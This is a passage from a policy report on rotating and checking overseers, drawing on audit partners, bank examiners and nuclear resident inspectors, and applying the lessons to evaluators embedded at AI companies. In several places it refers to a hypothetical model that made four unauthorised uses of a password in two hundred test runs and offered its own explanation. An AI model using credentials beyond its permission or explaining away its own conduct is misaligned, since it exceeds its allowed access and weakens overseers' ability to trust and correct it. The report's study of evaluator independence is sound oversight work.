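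Swedish surveys have had similar results. In *Auditors' identification with their clients*, Svanberg and Öhman (2015) surveyed 141 auditors at firms outside the Big Four and found that those who identified more with a client were more likely to give in to its preferred accounting treatment. In *Client-identified auditor's initial negotiation tactics*, 152 experienced audit partners described how they would negotiate with their largest client in a hypothetical dispute. The more they identified with the client, the more likely they were to choose to concede or compromise.

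These results rely on auditors' self-reports, and auditors may not know how they would behave in a real dispute. It is also uncertain whether attachment leads to concessions. A partner who concedes a lot may come to like the client because their meetings are pleasant, or a client with honest accounts may deserve both the affection and the concessions. Even so, these results are more relevant to emotional attachment than the experiments with pleading robots, because the participants were professionals thinking about clients they actually oversee.

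Bamber and Iyer's research also suggests an alternative to removing auditors, which is to strengthen their identity as members of their profession, since this may offset their identification with a client. Bauer adds in *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience* that professional identity helps only if it is prominent in the auditor's mind when she makes the decision, and cites an argument that it has become less prominent in recent years. If Bauer is right, a reminder of professional duties just before a difficult decision might help more than an annual ethics course. But evaluating AI systems is a much younger occupation than auditing, so evaluators may have a weaker professional identity.

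### Why long relationships are hard to study

Comparing auditors who have served for two years with auditors who have served for twenty can be a misleading test of rotation, because companies usually choose when to replace their auditors. Depending on how a researcher sets up the comparison, this can make either new or long-serving auditors look worse than they are.

Suppose 100 companies each hire an auditor. Eighty have honest managers, and twenty have managers who want to exaggerate profits. Half the auditors in each group are strict and half are lenient, and no auditor ever becomes stricter or more lenient. After a year, the ten dishonest companies with strict auditors dismiss them and hire replacements, of whom five are strict and five lenient. The other ninety companies keep their auditors.

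In the second year, profits are exaggerated at five of the ten companies with new auditors (50%) and at ten of the ninety that kept theirs (11%). New auditors look far worse, although inexperience plays no part. Among the twenty companies with dishonest managers, the retained auditors look worse. All ten of them approve exaggerated profits, compared with five of the ten new auditors, although no auditor has become attached to a client.

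Real companies do some of this sorting. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that a company is more likely to change auditors after a critical report. They also cite several studies in which auditors' independence and decisions got worse as the relationship lengthened, but acknowledge that research on compulsory rotation itself has mixed results. Sorting could produce either pattern, so a simple link between length of service and bad accounts is little help to a regulator deciding whether to impose a limit.

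AI companies could make the same mistake with their own records. If managers reassign evaluators for objecting too often, a disproportionate share of those who stay longest will be people who rarely object. A company that then compares long-serving staff with newcomers might blame attachment for the lower rate of objections, when its own staffing decisions caused it.

### When the calendar removes the partner

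Compulsory rotation avoids part of this problem because a partner's departure depends on the date rather than on whether the client likes her. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used compulsory rotation to study partners in China. They had unusual data on audit adjustments, the corrections an auditor requires before a company publishes its accounts. Outsiders normally see only the finished accounts and can't tell whether the auditor caught any mistakes. The final sample covered 6,341 company-years from 2006 to 2010, according to CUHK Business School.

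Adjustments were significantly more frequent in a departing partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the new partner's first year. Supporters of rotation would predict the increase under the new partner, since a newcomer can question what her predecessor had got used to. The increase before departure is more surprising, because the departing partner knew the client as well as she ever would. Zhang suggests that partners clean up a client's accounts before a colleague takes over and sees their work.

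More adjustments don't necessarily mean better audits. The old and new partners might have disagreed, with one changing the figures and the other changing them back, but ACCA (2018), the accountants' professional body, reports that the researchers found no evidence that new partners reversed adjustments from their predecessors' final year. Companies might also have drafted worse accounts around the time of a change, though they had no obvious reason to do so in the departing partner's last year.

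The last-year increase complicates the theory of unintended bias. If partners could find more errors once they expected a successor, they could probably have found at least some of them earlier. They may have seen the errors and let them pass, or they may have looked harder once they expected an expert to check their work. Moore and colleagues would favour the second explanation. They cite laboratory research in which people reason more self-critically when they must answer to respected experts whose views they can't easily guess.

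Either way, some of the benefit came from the approaching handover rather than the newcomer's fresh view. An organisation gets this benefit only if the overseer knows in advance when she will leave and expects her successor to examine her decisions. An AI company would lose it by abruptly reassigning an evaluator or giving her successor no time to repeat old tests. A company that wanted to keep an experienced evaluator could get some of the benefit by having a colleague review her files every year.

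Another study of China, *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014), examined 273 listed companies between 2004 and 2011. Audit quality improved in the three years after a compulsory change of partner, most clearly in provinces where a few large firms did not dominate auditing and the legal system was less developed. It did not improve where a few large firms did dominate or legal conventions were more developed. This is a reason for caution about applying the Chinese results to countries where the Big Four audit most large companies, or to the AI industry, where few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models.

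Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014) found in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* that companies' financial reporting was worse in a new partner's first two years than in the outgoing partner's last two, particularly at larger clients. The difficulties were concentrated in the first year for Big Four partners but lasted at least three years for partners at other firms, which would be more than half of a five-year term.

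The comparison may exaggerate the damage. If partners elsewhere take special care before they leave, as those in China do, an outgoing partner's last years are better than her usual work, and almost any successor will look worse by comparison. It would be fairer to compare the successor with the middle of the outgoing partner's term. But this extra care can't easily explain why the problems lasted longer at smaller firms, where a new partner may have fewer colleagues who know the client or its industry. The loss of knowledge seems real, and an organisation with more experts can probably cope with it better.

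When a cooling-off period ends, the client may want the old partner back. In China, the period is only two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that clients were more likely to get their old partner back if they had undergone larger audit adjustments just before the two years ended. These clients may have hoped for gentler treatment, though returning to someone who already knows the business also saves money. A partner who expects to return has a reason to stay on good terms with the client while she is away.

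### What changes when the firm leaves too

Replacing a partner and replacing a firm remove different sources of bias. A new partner from the same firm is not friends with the client's managers, but her employer still wants to keep the client. She may also hesitate to reject an accounting method that her colleagues approved for years, which could embarrass the firm or expose it to lawsuits. However, she inherits the firm's files and can ask her predecessor about odd figures.

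A new firm has no earlier approvals to defend, and may even enjoy finding a competitor's mistakes. This gives the outgoing firm a stronger reason to correct the accounts before it leaves. The outgoing firm also has no future audit fees to protect in its final year, although it may hope to sell the company other services later. But the new firm has to learn the business almost from the beginning, and it may have offered a low price to win the work. Moore and colleagues describe such discounts as a way for auditors to signal that they will be accommodating, and cite some evidence that discounting does make auditors more willing to give in to clients.

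The evidence from China concerns partners who handed over to colleagues at the same firm, which kept its knowledge of the company and its commercial interest. It therefore can't show whether a company should change firms. Changing firms could bring larger benefits and larger losses, and estimating the net effect requires evidence about such changes. Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor who worked with two other academics to compare the two options, told Treasury & Risk that moving from partner rotation to firm rotation would achieve little.

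Sarbanes-Oxley had also ordered a study of firm rotation, which Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) published in November 2003. *Audit rotation misinformation* quotes its conclusion that firm rotation may not be the most efficient way to improve audit quality, given the loss of the previous auditor's institutional knowledge. Moore and colleagues thought opponents of rotation overstated this risk. They argued that being too close to a client endangers an audit as much as being unfamiliar with it, and that firms would guard their reputations more carefully if they regularly had to find new clients.

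For an AI company, giving an evaluator's job to a colleague is like changing the audit partner. Bringing in an outside organisation is closer to changing the audit firm, but the newcomers would depend on the company's staff to explain how its systems and tests work.

### Why the United States dropped firm rotation

In August 2011, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that Sarbanes-Oxley created to inspect audit firms, revived the idea by asking for comments on it. The board gave a different reason from the European regulation (PCAOB, 2011). The board's chairman, James Doty, emphasised that the client pays the auditor, and said term limits might reduce the pressure on firms to protect long relationships at investors' expense. The board asked whether a rule should apply only to relationships longer than ten years, or only to the largest companies.

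Doty told CFO that more than eight years of inspections had found hundreds of audit failures by the largest firms, all of which were technically able to do better. Some of the board's investor advisers had complained that auditors were too cosy with managers. But a failed audit can have many causes, including haste and poor training. Cooley's *PCAOB Votes to Issue Concept Release Regarding Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* (2011) quotes Doty acknowledging that inspectors could not always link a particular failure to a lack of objectivity.

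That gap in the evidence may be unavoidable. Moore and colleagues point out that an auditor who is unaware of her bias will never write an email admitting to it. Without such proof, a regulator can't easily show that rotation addresses the cause of the failures, but waiting for it would mean not acting.

Companies, audit committees and accounting firms strongly opposed mandatory rotation, according to WilmerHale's *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project*. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321–62 for a bill to forbid the PCAOB from requiring it (Journal of Accountancy 2013). The bill's sponsors argued that rotation would disrupt companies and lower audit quality in a new firm's first years. They also claimed it would weaken audit committees and discourage companies from going public (Hamilton 2013).

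The bill did not become law. ProPublica's *H.R.1564* lists no major action after 9 July 2013, the day after the House debate. But NYSSCPA's *PCAOB chair says board won't push on audit rotation* reports that in February 2014 Doty told the SEC the board was no longer actively working on a term limit. In the United States, individual audit partners still rotate, but a company can keep the same audit firm.

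Moore and colleagues had also described a way to deal with the client's power over the auditor without limiting how long the auditor could serve. Under a 2002 proposal by the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen, companies would have to buy insurance against lawsuits over inaccurate accounts instead of having to undergo regular audits. The insurer would hire the auditor and set the premium according to its confidence in the figures. It would want to know about exaggerated profits early, because it would have to pay the shareholders who sued over them.

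## Bank examiners and limits on their time at one bank

Ronen's insurance proposal would have stopped companies from choosing their own auditors, and banks already have no say in who examines them. Bank examiners are government employees who check whether a bank is financially sound and obeys the law, and a bank can't dismiss one for writing a harsh report. Banks have some leverage, since their fees fund some regulators and a bank can sometimes change regulators by changing its charter. But an examiner has much less to fear from a bank than an auditor has from a client. If an examiner goes easy on a bank, it is more likely because she has known its staff for a long time, relies on its managers for information, or hopes to work there.

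### How examiners work at a large bank

Three federal agencies share supervision of American banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has reviewed how well they guard against capture by the banks they supervise. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), the agencies typically assess a bank with less than $10 billion in assets in a single examination. At the largest banks, a dedicated team works year-round.

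GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) describes how Federal Reserve examiners meet regularly with a bank's managers and read its internal reports. If something looks odd, they investigate further or formally examine one part of the business. Other teams compare several banks on a single issue, such as whether each could survive a severe recession. An examiner who works on one bank learns its business in detail, but much of what she knows comes from the people she is supposed to check.

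Some examiners also have their offices inside the bank, which is why Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to them. In 2013, an international panel commissioned by the OCC warned that examiners may "get stale and become too familiar" with a bank's middle managers. It recommended moving teams to shared OCC offices where practical. This is a milder measure than rotation, because an examiner who moves out keeps her knowledge of the bank and loses only some of the daily contact. But the OCC dropped the plan in 2017. Its head called the move impractical, according to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). Federal Reserve officials told GAO they were increasingly moving staff off bank premises, partly to stop them from adopting the bankers' outlook.

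Other officials review the work of the examiners closest to a bank before their agency makes a final decision. At the OCC, a lead examiner combines the team's findings in a memorandum, and specialists and senior managers review it before the agency writes to the bank. At the Federal Reserve, the team recommends a rating and a committee of senior officials approves the final one. A biased examiner would therefore do the most harm by omitting or playing down findings.

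### How long examiners may stay

The American agencies limit the terms of some supervisors and not others. The table gives the rules as GAO described them in its reviews.

| Agency and post | Longest assignment | Year of review |
|---|---|---|
| OCC examiner-in-charge of a large bank | 5 years, then a different bank | 2019 |
| OCC team lead at a large bank | 10 years, then a different post | 2019 |
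| OCC deputy comptroller, who manages several large banks | No limit | 2019 |
| Federal Reserve manager of a large-bank team | 5 years | 2017 |
| FDIC examiner-in-charge of a small bank | 2 consecutive examinations | 2024 |
| FDIC case manager for a large bank | No limit | 2024 |

OCC team leads who reach the limit can take their next post at the same bank, so someone could supervise a bank's lending risks for ten years and then its asset management for another ten. The OCC's policy covered only managers who made day-to-day supervisory decisions, who made up 23.2% of the staff in its large-bank division in August 2018. A union agreement excluded the other staff, although officials said they wanted to extend the policy to them.

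There is a reasonable case for leaving junior examiners in place, since they can tell a new examiner-in-charge which problems keep coming back and which managers tend to give incomplete answers. But they also write the first account of what is wrong at the bank, and the new leader relies on it until she knows the bank herself. If the whole team has grown fond of the bank's managers, replacing only its leader may change little for the first year.

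The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, also moves its team leaders between banks. Its teams combine the central bank's own staff with supervisors from national authorities.

GAO argues for rotation on the grounds that a bank has less reason to try to win over an examiner who will soon leave, because it gains less by succeeding. This differs from the familiarity threat in auditing. On this view, a time limit could help even if no examiner became attached, because it changes how the bank behaves. A ten-year limit, followed by another post at the same bank, would do little to discourage a patient bank from trying.

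GAO based its support for rotation on academic work about capture, general standards for running public agencies, and interviews with staff. GAO's review was of policies, and it did not measure whether new examiners give banks lower ratings than long-serving ones. The OCC did not measure this either when it assessed its own risk of capture. In 2019, GAO found that the OCC had used only two indicators, the tone of its press coverage and whether examiners were rotating on schedule. Tracking rotation can show that an examiner has stayed too long, but not whether the examiners who moved had been too lenient or whether their successors were stricter.

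The agencies could learn more from records they already hold. Researchers could compare the problems a team reported before and after its manager left on schedule, as with the Chinese audit partners. They would have to allow for changes at the bank, since a rating may fall because the bank itself has got worse.

### The dispute over FDIC case managers

The FDIC already rotates its lead examiners. The dispute concerns its case managers, who don't always work at the bank but have important authority over decisions about it. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that examiners described biased behaviour to the GAO, including potentially inappropriate informal meetings involving case managers. Several examiners said that managers had overridden their assessments of a bank without consulting the team or giving adequate reasons.

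The FDIC rejected GAO's recommendation that it consider rotating case managers at large banks. It argued that case managers are a separate safeguard against capture because they check the work of examiners who spend more time with the bank. GAO replied that it had found evidence of a risk of capture among the case managers themselves.

The FDIC is right that a second person with less daily contact can catch an examiner's bias. But that person can develop her own relationship with the bank's executives, and she may do more harm than a biased examiner if she can overrule the whole team. Still, a manager who overrides an examiner may simply have better judgement. GAO interviewed 109 examiners at the three agencies but did not choose them to be representative, so the interviews can't show how common the problem is.

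Without written reasons, an outsider can't distinguish a biased override from a sensible one. GAO therefore also recommended that FDIC managers formally consult the examination team before making substantive changes to its findings, and record any disagreement. The FDIC generally agreed. These steps would help whether or not case managers rotate, and the agency wouldn't lose any of the managers' experience by taking them.

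In June 2026, GAO still counted rotation among the recommendations that it thought deserved "timely and focused attention" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

### Riggs Bank and the one-year bar

Rotation limits how long examiners spend at a bank, but it doesn't stop them from hoping to work there afterwards. The OCC's lead examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington later took a job with the bank. Riggs had become notorious for weak controls against money laundering, including on accounts it held for the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. A move like this raises doubts about an examiner's earlier decisions even if all of them were honest.

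Congress responded with a cooling-off period in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. Anyone who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last twelve months at the agency may not work for that bank for a year after leaving. GAO reports that the penalties include a fine of up to $250,000 and a ban from the industry for up to five years.

When examiners rotate, the law may not cover the bank where they worked longest. Suppose an examiner leads the team at one bank for five years, rotates to a second bank, and resigns a year later. The law bars her from joining the second bank but not the first, where she had far longer to make friends. Other federal rules would still prevent her from representing the first bank before her old agency on specific matters she had handled. But she could take a job there immediately, and might have been hoping for one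 throughout her five years. An organisation that combines rotation with a cooling-off period should start the period for each company when the overseer last worked on it, and make it long enough to cover her next assignment.

The Federal Reserve originally applied the bar only to the most senior examiner on each team. In 2016 it extended the bar to deputies, team leaders and some others, because they also made important decisions. People who led examinations across several banks remained exempt, though GAO thought they might face similar temptations.

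The number of examiners who left for banks is uncertain because the Federal Reserve did not always ask where they were going. Between 2011 and July 2016, 198 examiners left the four regional Reserve Banks that supervised the largest financial firms. The Reserve Banks had no record of the next employer for 71 of them. Eighty of the other 127 joined financial firms, including 37 who went to firms in the same large-bank programme. GAO defined financial firms broadly enough to include some law firms and consultancies. It warned against generalising from the incomplete data, and changing jobs doesn't show that an examiner had been lenient.

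The OCC and the Federal Reserve also check for bias after the fact. When an examiner leaves for a bank she recently examined, colleagues are supposed to review her work on it. Among 86 questionnaires that departing OCC staff completed from 2015 to 2017, GAO found three cases where the OCC did not do this review even though the employee had worked on the new employer's affairs within the past year. One examiner had taken part in a review of the bank seven months before leaving to join it.

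Longer cooling-off periods would catch more conflicts. But according to some of the research that GAO reviewed, cooling-off periods can limit examiners' careers and make it harder for an agency to recruit good staff. AI companies and evaluation organisations hire from the same small pool of experts, so a strict cooling-off rule could leave an evaluator with few places to work.

### Recusal over mortgages, shares and relatives

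Bank examiners need bank accounts and may need mortgages, so the Federal Reserve has had to decide in detail which financial ties disqualify them. Of the 469 examiners GAO analysed who worked on the largest firms between 2011 and July 2016, 346 had at least one recorded conflict. The largest group, 214 people, had a home mortgage or life insurance policy with one of those firms, or a loan secured on one; 112 had a financial interest such as shares or a pension, and 77 had a relative who worked at a supervised firm.

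If the agency had removed all 346 from large-bank supervision, it would have lost almost three-quarters of these examiners. Instead, it bases each recusal on the examiner's specific conflict. An examiner with an ordinary home mortgage may not examine the company that made the loan, but may examine its affiliates. An examiner hired from a bank may not work on matters specific to that bank for at least a year. Examiners may not own bank shares, and new recruits have 90 days to sell any they hold.

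The agency also granted waivers to about 62 examiners between 2011 and 2015, mostly for financial interests. Only ten of these waivers came in 2014 and 2015, after the Federal Reserve had stopped issuing permanent waivers for such interests. Temporary waivers make sense when an expert is hard to replace, because the agency has to decide again later whether it still needs her.

The Federal Reserve's scheduling software automatically warns staff when they assign a full-time examiner to a bank where she has a conflict of interest. In 2019 the OCC had no policy of checking for conflicts when it put teams together, and it rejected GAO's recommendation to adopt one. It argued that such checks would weaken employees' sense of personal responsibility. But an employee can forget a conflict or misread the rules, and a second check doesn't stop her from taking responsibility.

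These categories don't cover an examiner who admires a bank's managers or has come to see the bank's problems as they do. GAO acknowledged that conflict-of-interest rules do little against such shared attitudes.

### Deference at the New York Fed

Examiners can also learn leniency from their own colleagues. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which oversees many of the largest firms, hired David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to draw lessons from the financial crisis. Beim later told a Senate hearing that the New York Fed had suffered from weak capture, meaning that it did not strictly enforce its requirements because it deferred to the firms it supervised. The New York Fed's president said it had reorganised its supervision group in response to Beim's report, to promote unbiased analysis.

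Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and worked on its supervision of Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded meetings with colleagues, and the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. She said it fired her for refusing to soften a finding that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. When the recordings became public in 2014, critics accused supervisors of being too timid with the firm. The New York Fed rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

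Her case shows a limit of rotation. A newcomer's fresh view helps only if she can get an unwelcome finding past colleagues who have been there longer. If an entire office defers to the firms it supervises, moving its managers from one firm to another won't change that. Her case doesn't prove that the New York Fed was captured, because colleagues who disagree with a new examiner may have good reasons.

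Later reviews found that much depended on who led a team. In 2016 the Federal Reserve's inspector general reported that some New York managers encouraged open discussion, while others were highly prescriptive, required little documentation, and did not let examiners deal with the firm unless the manager was present. A five-year limit might greatly benefit a team under a prescriptive manager, but it would also remove good managers after five years.

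The inspector general also found that none of the four Reserve Banks supervising the largest firms had a formal way for examiners to report a dissenting view. The Federal Reserve introduced one in August 2017. Its supervisory teams must also include a slide on disagreements when they present their annual assessment of a firm, and two examiners told GAO that this was useful. An AI company could require its risk reports to describe disagreements too. An evaluator whose colleagues wanted to treat the four runs as a minor fault could then put her objection before the people who approve the release.

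### Records that outlast the examiner

Disagreements are easier to judge later if somebody writes them down. When the Federal Reserve reviewed its own teams, it found too little documentation at the Reserve Banks in New York and Richmond to establish how far they had recorded their consideration of dissenting views. New York then introduced a standard form for recording changes to findings, and Richmond began sending a note-taker to the meetings.

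The OCC kept fewer records. GAO found that the OCC did not require teams to document the internal discussions behind important decisions or their communications with the bank. The OCC also required teams to delete drafts of key documents. GAO could see what individual examiners had concluded and what the OCC eventually told the bank, but not how the OCC got from one to the other. If a manager had removed a serious criticism after a call from the bank, the final letter would not have shown it.

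The OCC refused to change these practices. It said that recording deliberations would take time from supervision without improving it, that old drafts made files harder to search, and that several layers of review already protected against capture. The concern about time is legitimate, particularly for minor findings. But the layers of review are less reassuring when nobody can later see what the reviewers changed.

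GAO wanted better records mainly to expose biased decisions, but they would also save work when examiners rotate. A new examiner-in-charge who reads only the final letters can't tell which criticisms her predecessor considered and dropped, so her team may have to investigate them again. A full record might also make a departing examiner more careful, as the approaching handover seems to have done for audit partners in China.

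### The change of team at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, shows what can go wrong around a handover. The Federal Reserve supervises banks with assets of $10 billion to $100 billion in one programme and larger American banks in another. Silicon Valley Bank outgrew the first programme and moved to the second, which brought a change of supervisory team. The Federal Reserve describes this change in its own review of the failure, published in April 2023.

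The handover may well have slowed the Federal Reserve down, because a new team has to understand a bank before it can defend a severe finding, and this bank had been growing fast. But according to GAO, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had identified numerous concerns as early as 2018 at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, two banks that failed in the same month. Neither agency issued an enforcement action, which would have required the banks to fix the problems. The earlier team was still in charge at Silicon Valley Bank in 2018, so the handover can't explain the whole delay.

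GAO identified other causes that would have affected any team. The Federal Reserve had no enforceable guidelines on corporate governance and risk management, which may have delayed stronger action. GAO also recommended that the Federal Reserve clarify its procedures for escalating concerns and add measurable criteria. It is difficult to work out how many months the change of team added to the delay beyond the effect of these weaknesses.

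Opponents of rotation can point to a new team that was learning its job while the bank's condition worsened, and supporters can point to an experienced team that knew about problems for years and did not force the bank to solve them. Neither inference is very strong, because the bank's growth triggered the change of team, whereas a scheduled rotation would normally replace one manager and leave the rest of the team and the applicable rules as they were.

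In August 2023 the FDIC advised its examiners to consider enforcement action whenever a bank repeated a serious problem or had not corrected it by the end of an examination cycle. This advice would have helped whichever team was in charge. The deadline still applies when a new examiner takes over, and she doesn't need years of experience with the bank to see that it has passed. An AI company could set a similar deadline for each serious fault in a model. If the evaluator's successor arrived while the four password incidents were still unexplained, she would have to restrict the model by a certain date or explain in writing why she was waiting.

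## Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and airlines

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed "resident inspectors" full-time at power plants since 1978. Plants often depend on these inspectors, who live nearby, to notice faults. The NRC has changed the limit on their stay five times, most recently in 2025. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees American airlines, faced calls for a similar limit in 2008, after one of its supervisors let Southwest Airlines fly planes that were overdue for crack inspections.

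### The resident inspector's job

Before 1978, NRC inspectors travelled to plants from regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time on site, much of it reading records, according to GAO's 1983 report *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*. A resident inspector can watch the work and check what the plant's operator tells her. She is also usually the first NRC employee to investigate when something goes wrong.

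Under the NRC (2026) inspection manual issued in June, a site with one or two reactors normally has two residents, and a site with three reactors has three. Inspectors spend at least 50 hours a year at each site during nights, weekends and holidays, and avoid a predictable schedule. Regional specialists inspect particular areas, and regional managers oversee enforcement decisions. A resident's influence therefore comes mostly from what she reports.

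Some of a resident inspector's possible ties to the plant are easy to regulate. Federal ethics rules bar NRC employees, their spouses and their minor children from owning shares in listed nuclear companies, and allow only small gifts. In one case GAO described, a regional inspector accepted free tickets to an entertainment event from a utility's employee. The NRC suspended him for 30 days without pay and barred him from inspecting that utility's plant again.

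Friendship and sympathy are harder to regulate, so the NRC looks at behaviour. Its March 2025 *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as being "free from both partiality and antagonism" towards an operator and its employees. Managers judge this from patterns in an inspector's conduct, including in her personal relationships. Treating hostility as a bias would be sensible for AI evaluators too, since someone who has come to dislike a model could misread its test results.

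### From three years to ten

The NRC has never settled on how long resident inspectors should stay at a plant. The earlier changes in this table come from a history in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), which Callan gave the agency's commissioners when he was its executive director for operations.

| Year of decision | Longest stay at one plant | Main reason |
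|---|---|---|
| 1978 (start of programme) | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover and costly moves |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | GAO's warning about losing experienced staff |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look at each plant |
| 1998 | 7 years | Budget savings |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts |

The seven-year limit grew out of a temporary budget measure. In 1997 the commissioners approved a budget that would suspend five-year relocations for two years, which the NRC expected to save $1.75 million. According to a footnote, the suspension could also serve as a trial of longer stays. The following August, *Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1998) recorded the commissioners' decision to offer all residents seven years because of "the realities of the budget situation". They left open a return to five years if money allowed, but the agency never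 went back.

By 2024, one NRC policy set a flat seven-year limit on inspectors' stays, while a new process let managers approve longer ones for reasons that included efficiency. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that such inconsistency could undermine perceptions of the agency's integrity and create the appearance of a conflict of interest. In response, the NRC removed the flat limit and kept the more flexible policy.

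In September 2025 the commissioners raised the general limit to ten years because the agency was still struggling to fill resident posts (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2025). Hanson had blamed part of the difficulty on making inspectors move at least every seven years (*Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, 2025). Seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, although NRC figures showed improvement from earlier years. In June 2026 the agency added the ten-year limit to its manual for power plants, then extended it to certain nuclear fuel facilities (NRC, *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program*, 2026).

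NRC staff argued that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity during the longer stays. The commissioners ordered a later assessment of how the changes affected recruitment and retention, but their memorandum did not require staff to check whether inspectors report fewer problems in their ninth year than in their third. The agency could therefore find that the policy had filled its vacancies and still not know how it had affected inspections.

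The limit covers all of an inspector's time at a power plant, even if she is promoted there. This avoids a gap in the OCC's rule for bank examiners, which let team leads take a new post at the same bank. A resident may return after at least four years of other assignments, but a senior official has to record the reasons. One consideration is whether the plant's senior managers have changed since she left, which makes sense if the worry is her relationships with them.

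### What a compulsory move costs

In the early 1980s, federal allowances did not cover the full cost of moving for inspectors. GAO reported the NRC's estimate that each move would cost a resident inspector $7,700 on average. The NRC had planned to move residents at least every five years but had not yet forced anyone to move, because it feared that many would resign.

The agency had some reason to worry. When it began sending regional inspectors to live near plants, the share of reactor inspectors leaving each year rose from 3.5% to 17%. Most of those who left were regional inspectors who had been told to move or expected to be. New inspectors then needed 18 to 24 months of training, so each resignation left a long gap.

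Even an experienced inspector has to learn a new plant, because designs and operating procedures differ. Residents generally told GAO that this took one or two years. Some said that isolated faults they noticed early in their stay later formed patterns that led them to deeper problems. An inspector who needs two years to learn a plant spends 40% of a five-year stay learning it, but only 20% of a ten-year stay.

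GAO concluded that the NRC should encourage moves but not require them, and the NRC dropped its fixed limit in January 1984. But the evidence on objectivity was weak. GAO had interviewed 21 residents, who were not chosen at random and had a personal interest in staying where they were. It noted that the NRC had not found objectivity to be a significant problem, but acknowledged that the agency had limited means of testing it. Canada's regulator also reported no suspected objectivity problems in about 20 years without requiring moves, but GAO did not describe how the regulator had looked for them.

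The limit may also have mattered less than ordinary turnover. In November 1997, when the maximum was five years, residents had been at their current plants for an average of 1.36 years and senior residents for 2.13 years. These figures include people partway through a stay, so completed stays were longer, but even if they were twice as long, they would average less than five years. In fiscal year 1997, 39 inspectors, about 22% of the total, left the resident programme. Of these, 17 left the agency altogether, including one who retired.

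So many inspectors were leaving that the agency was sending some trainees to plants within six months of hiring them, and they finished qualifying on the job. Frequent turnover brings in new inspectors, but they may not know enough to notice what their predecessors missed. The NRC now tries to set a minimum stay as well as a maximum. Residents should not move again within four years of relocating unless a senior official approves it.

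The agency also tries to ease the change. A power plant's new resident may arrive up to a year before the old one leaves, and fuel facilities aim for about three months of overlap. Under the 2025 decision, departing residents give up their authority over the plant but can normally work remotely for up to three years, so they don't have to move house or take their children out of school straight away.

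An AI company could rotate its evaluators without relocating them, since they can usually change models without changing cities. Callan made a similar point about the NRC's project managers at headquarters, who also had a desired limit of five years with one plant but did not have to move. An evaluator would still need time to learn the new model. If developers replace a model every year or two, she may have barely finished learning it when it is retired, and a fixed term could remove her just as she has learned it.

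### Checks on inspectors who stay

GAO suggested several ways to protect objectivity without moving residents permanently. Some regional offices already changed a resident's supervisor every three years, visited plants monthly instead of quarterly, or sent residents to other plants for about two weeks. Most residents GAO interviewed liked the idea of temporary assignments. One said it is easier to judge whether a plant is clean enough after seeing how clean other plants are.

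The NRC now requires resident inspectors to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. An AI company could easily do the same. If the evaluator spent a week testing a different model, she would have a better idea of whether four unauthorised uses of a password in two hundred runs were unusual.

Supervisors are also supposed to watch each inspector at work at least once a year and talk to residents several times a week. They assess each inspector's objectivity in her annual review. One of their questions is whether she independently verifies what the operator tells her. A manager could ask the same about an evaluator who had accepted a model's explanation of its own behaviour.

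Other criteria could penalise an inspector who sees a danger that her managers have missed. Early NRC guidance, which GAO reprinted in its 1983 report, treated supporting management's final decisions and generally agreeing with managers about how serious an event was as signs of objectivity. The 2025 policy still includes criteria on following the agency's positions and avoiding personal interpretations. Regulators do need some consistency, since an operator can't follow contradictory instructions from two inspectors.

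NRC managers also ask the plant's staff how inspectors are performing. This may reveal a rude or careless inspector, but plant managers have less reason to complain about one who is too lenient. The NRC tells its managers to check whether adverse comments are valid, which guards against unfair complaints but doesn't help identify a lenient inspector who receives only praise.

Visits by outsiders are a stronger safeguard because they don't depend on the resident or the operator to report a problem. But the NRC is reducing them. In March 2026 it adopted changes that, together with other measures, cut its baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency says plants have become safer since 2000. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) reports that each operating plant will keep at least two residents,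 and that their presence should reduce the need for regional inspections, which tend to be broader. The plants may need less inspection, but the NRC is allowing residents to stay longer while sending fewer outsiders who might notice if the residents' judgement has slipped.

### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of its reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the pressurised water. The corrosion had developed over several years while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had resident inspectors at the plant.

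Later reviews give more support to other explanations than to the idea that the inspectors had grown too comfortable with the operator. GAO concluded in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or passed on all they knew. Boric acid had collected on the lid, and rust had repeatedly clogged air filters in the reactor building. An inspector who didn't know how quickly the acid could corrode steel might have treated these as separate maintenance nuisances.

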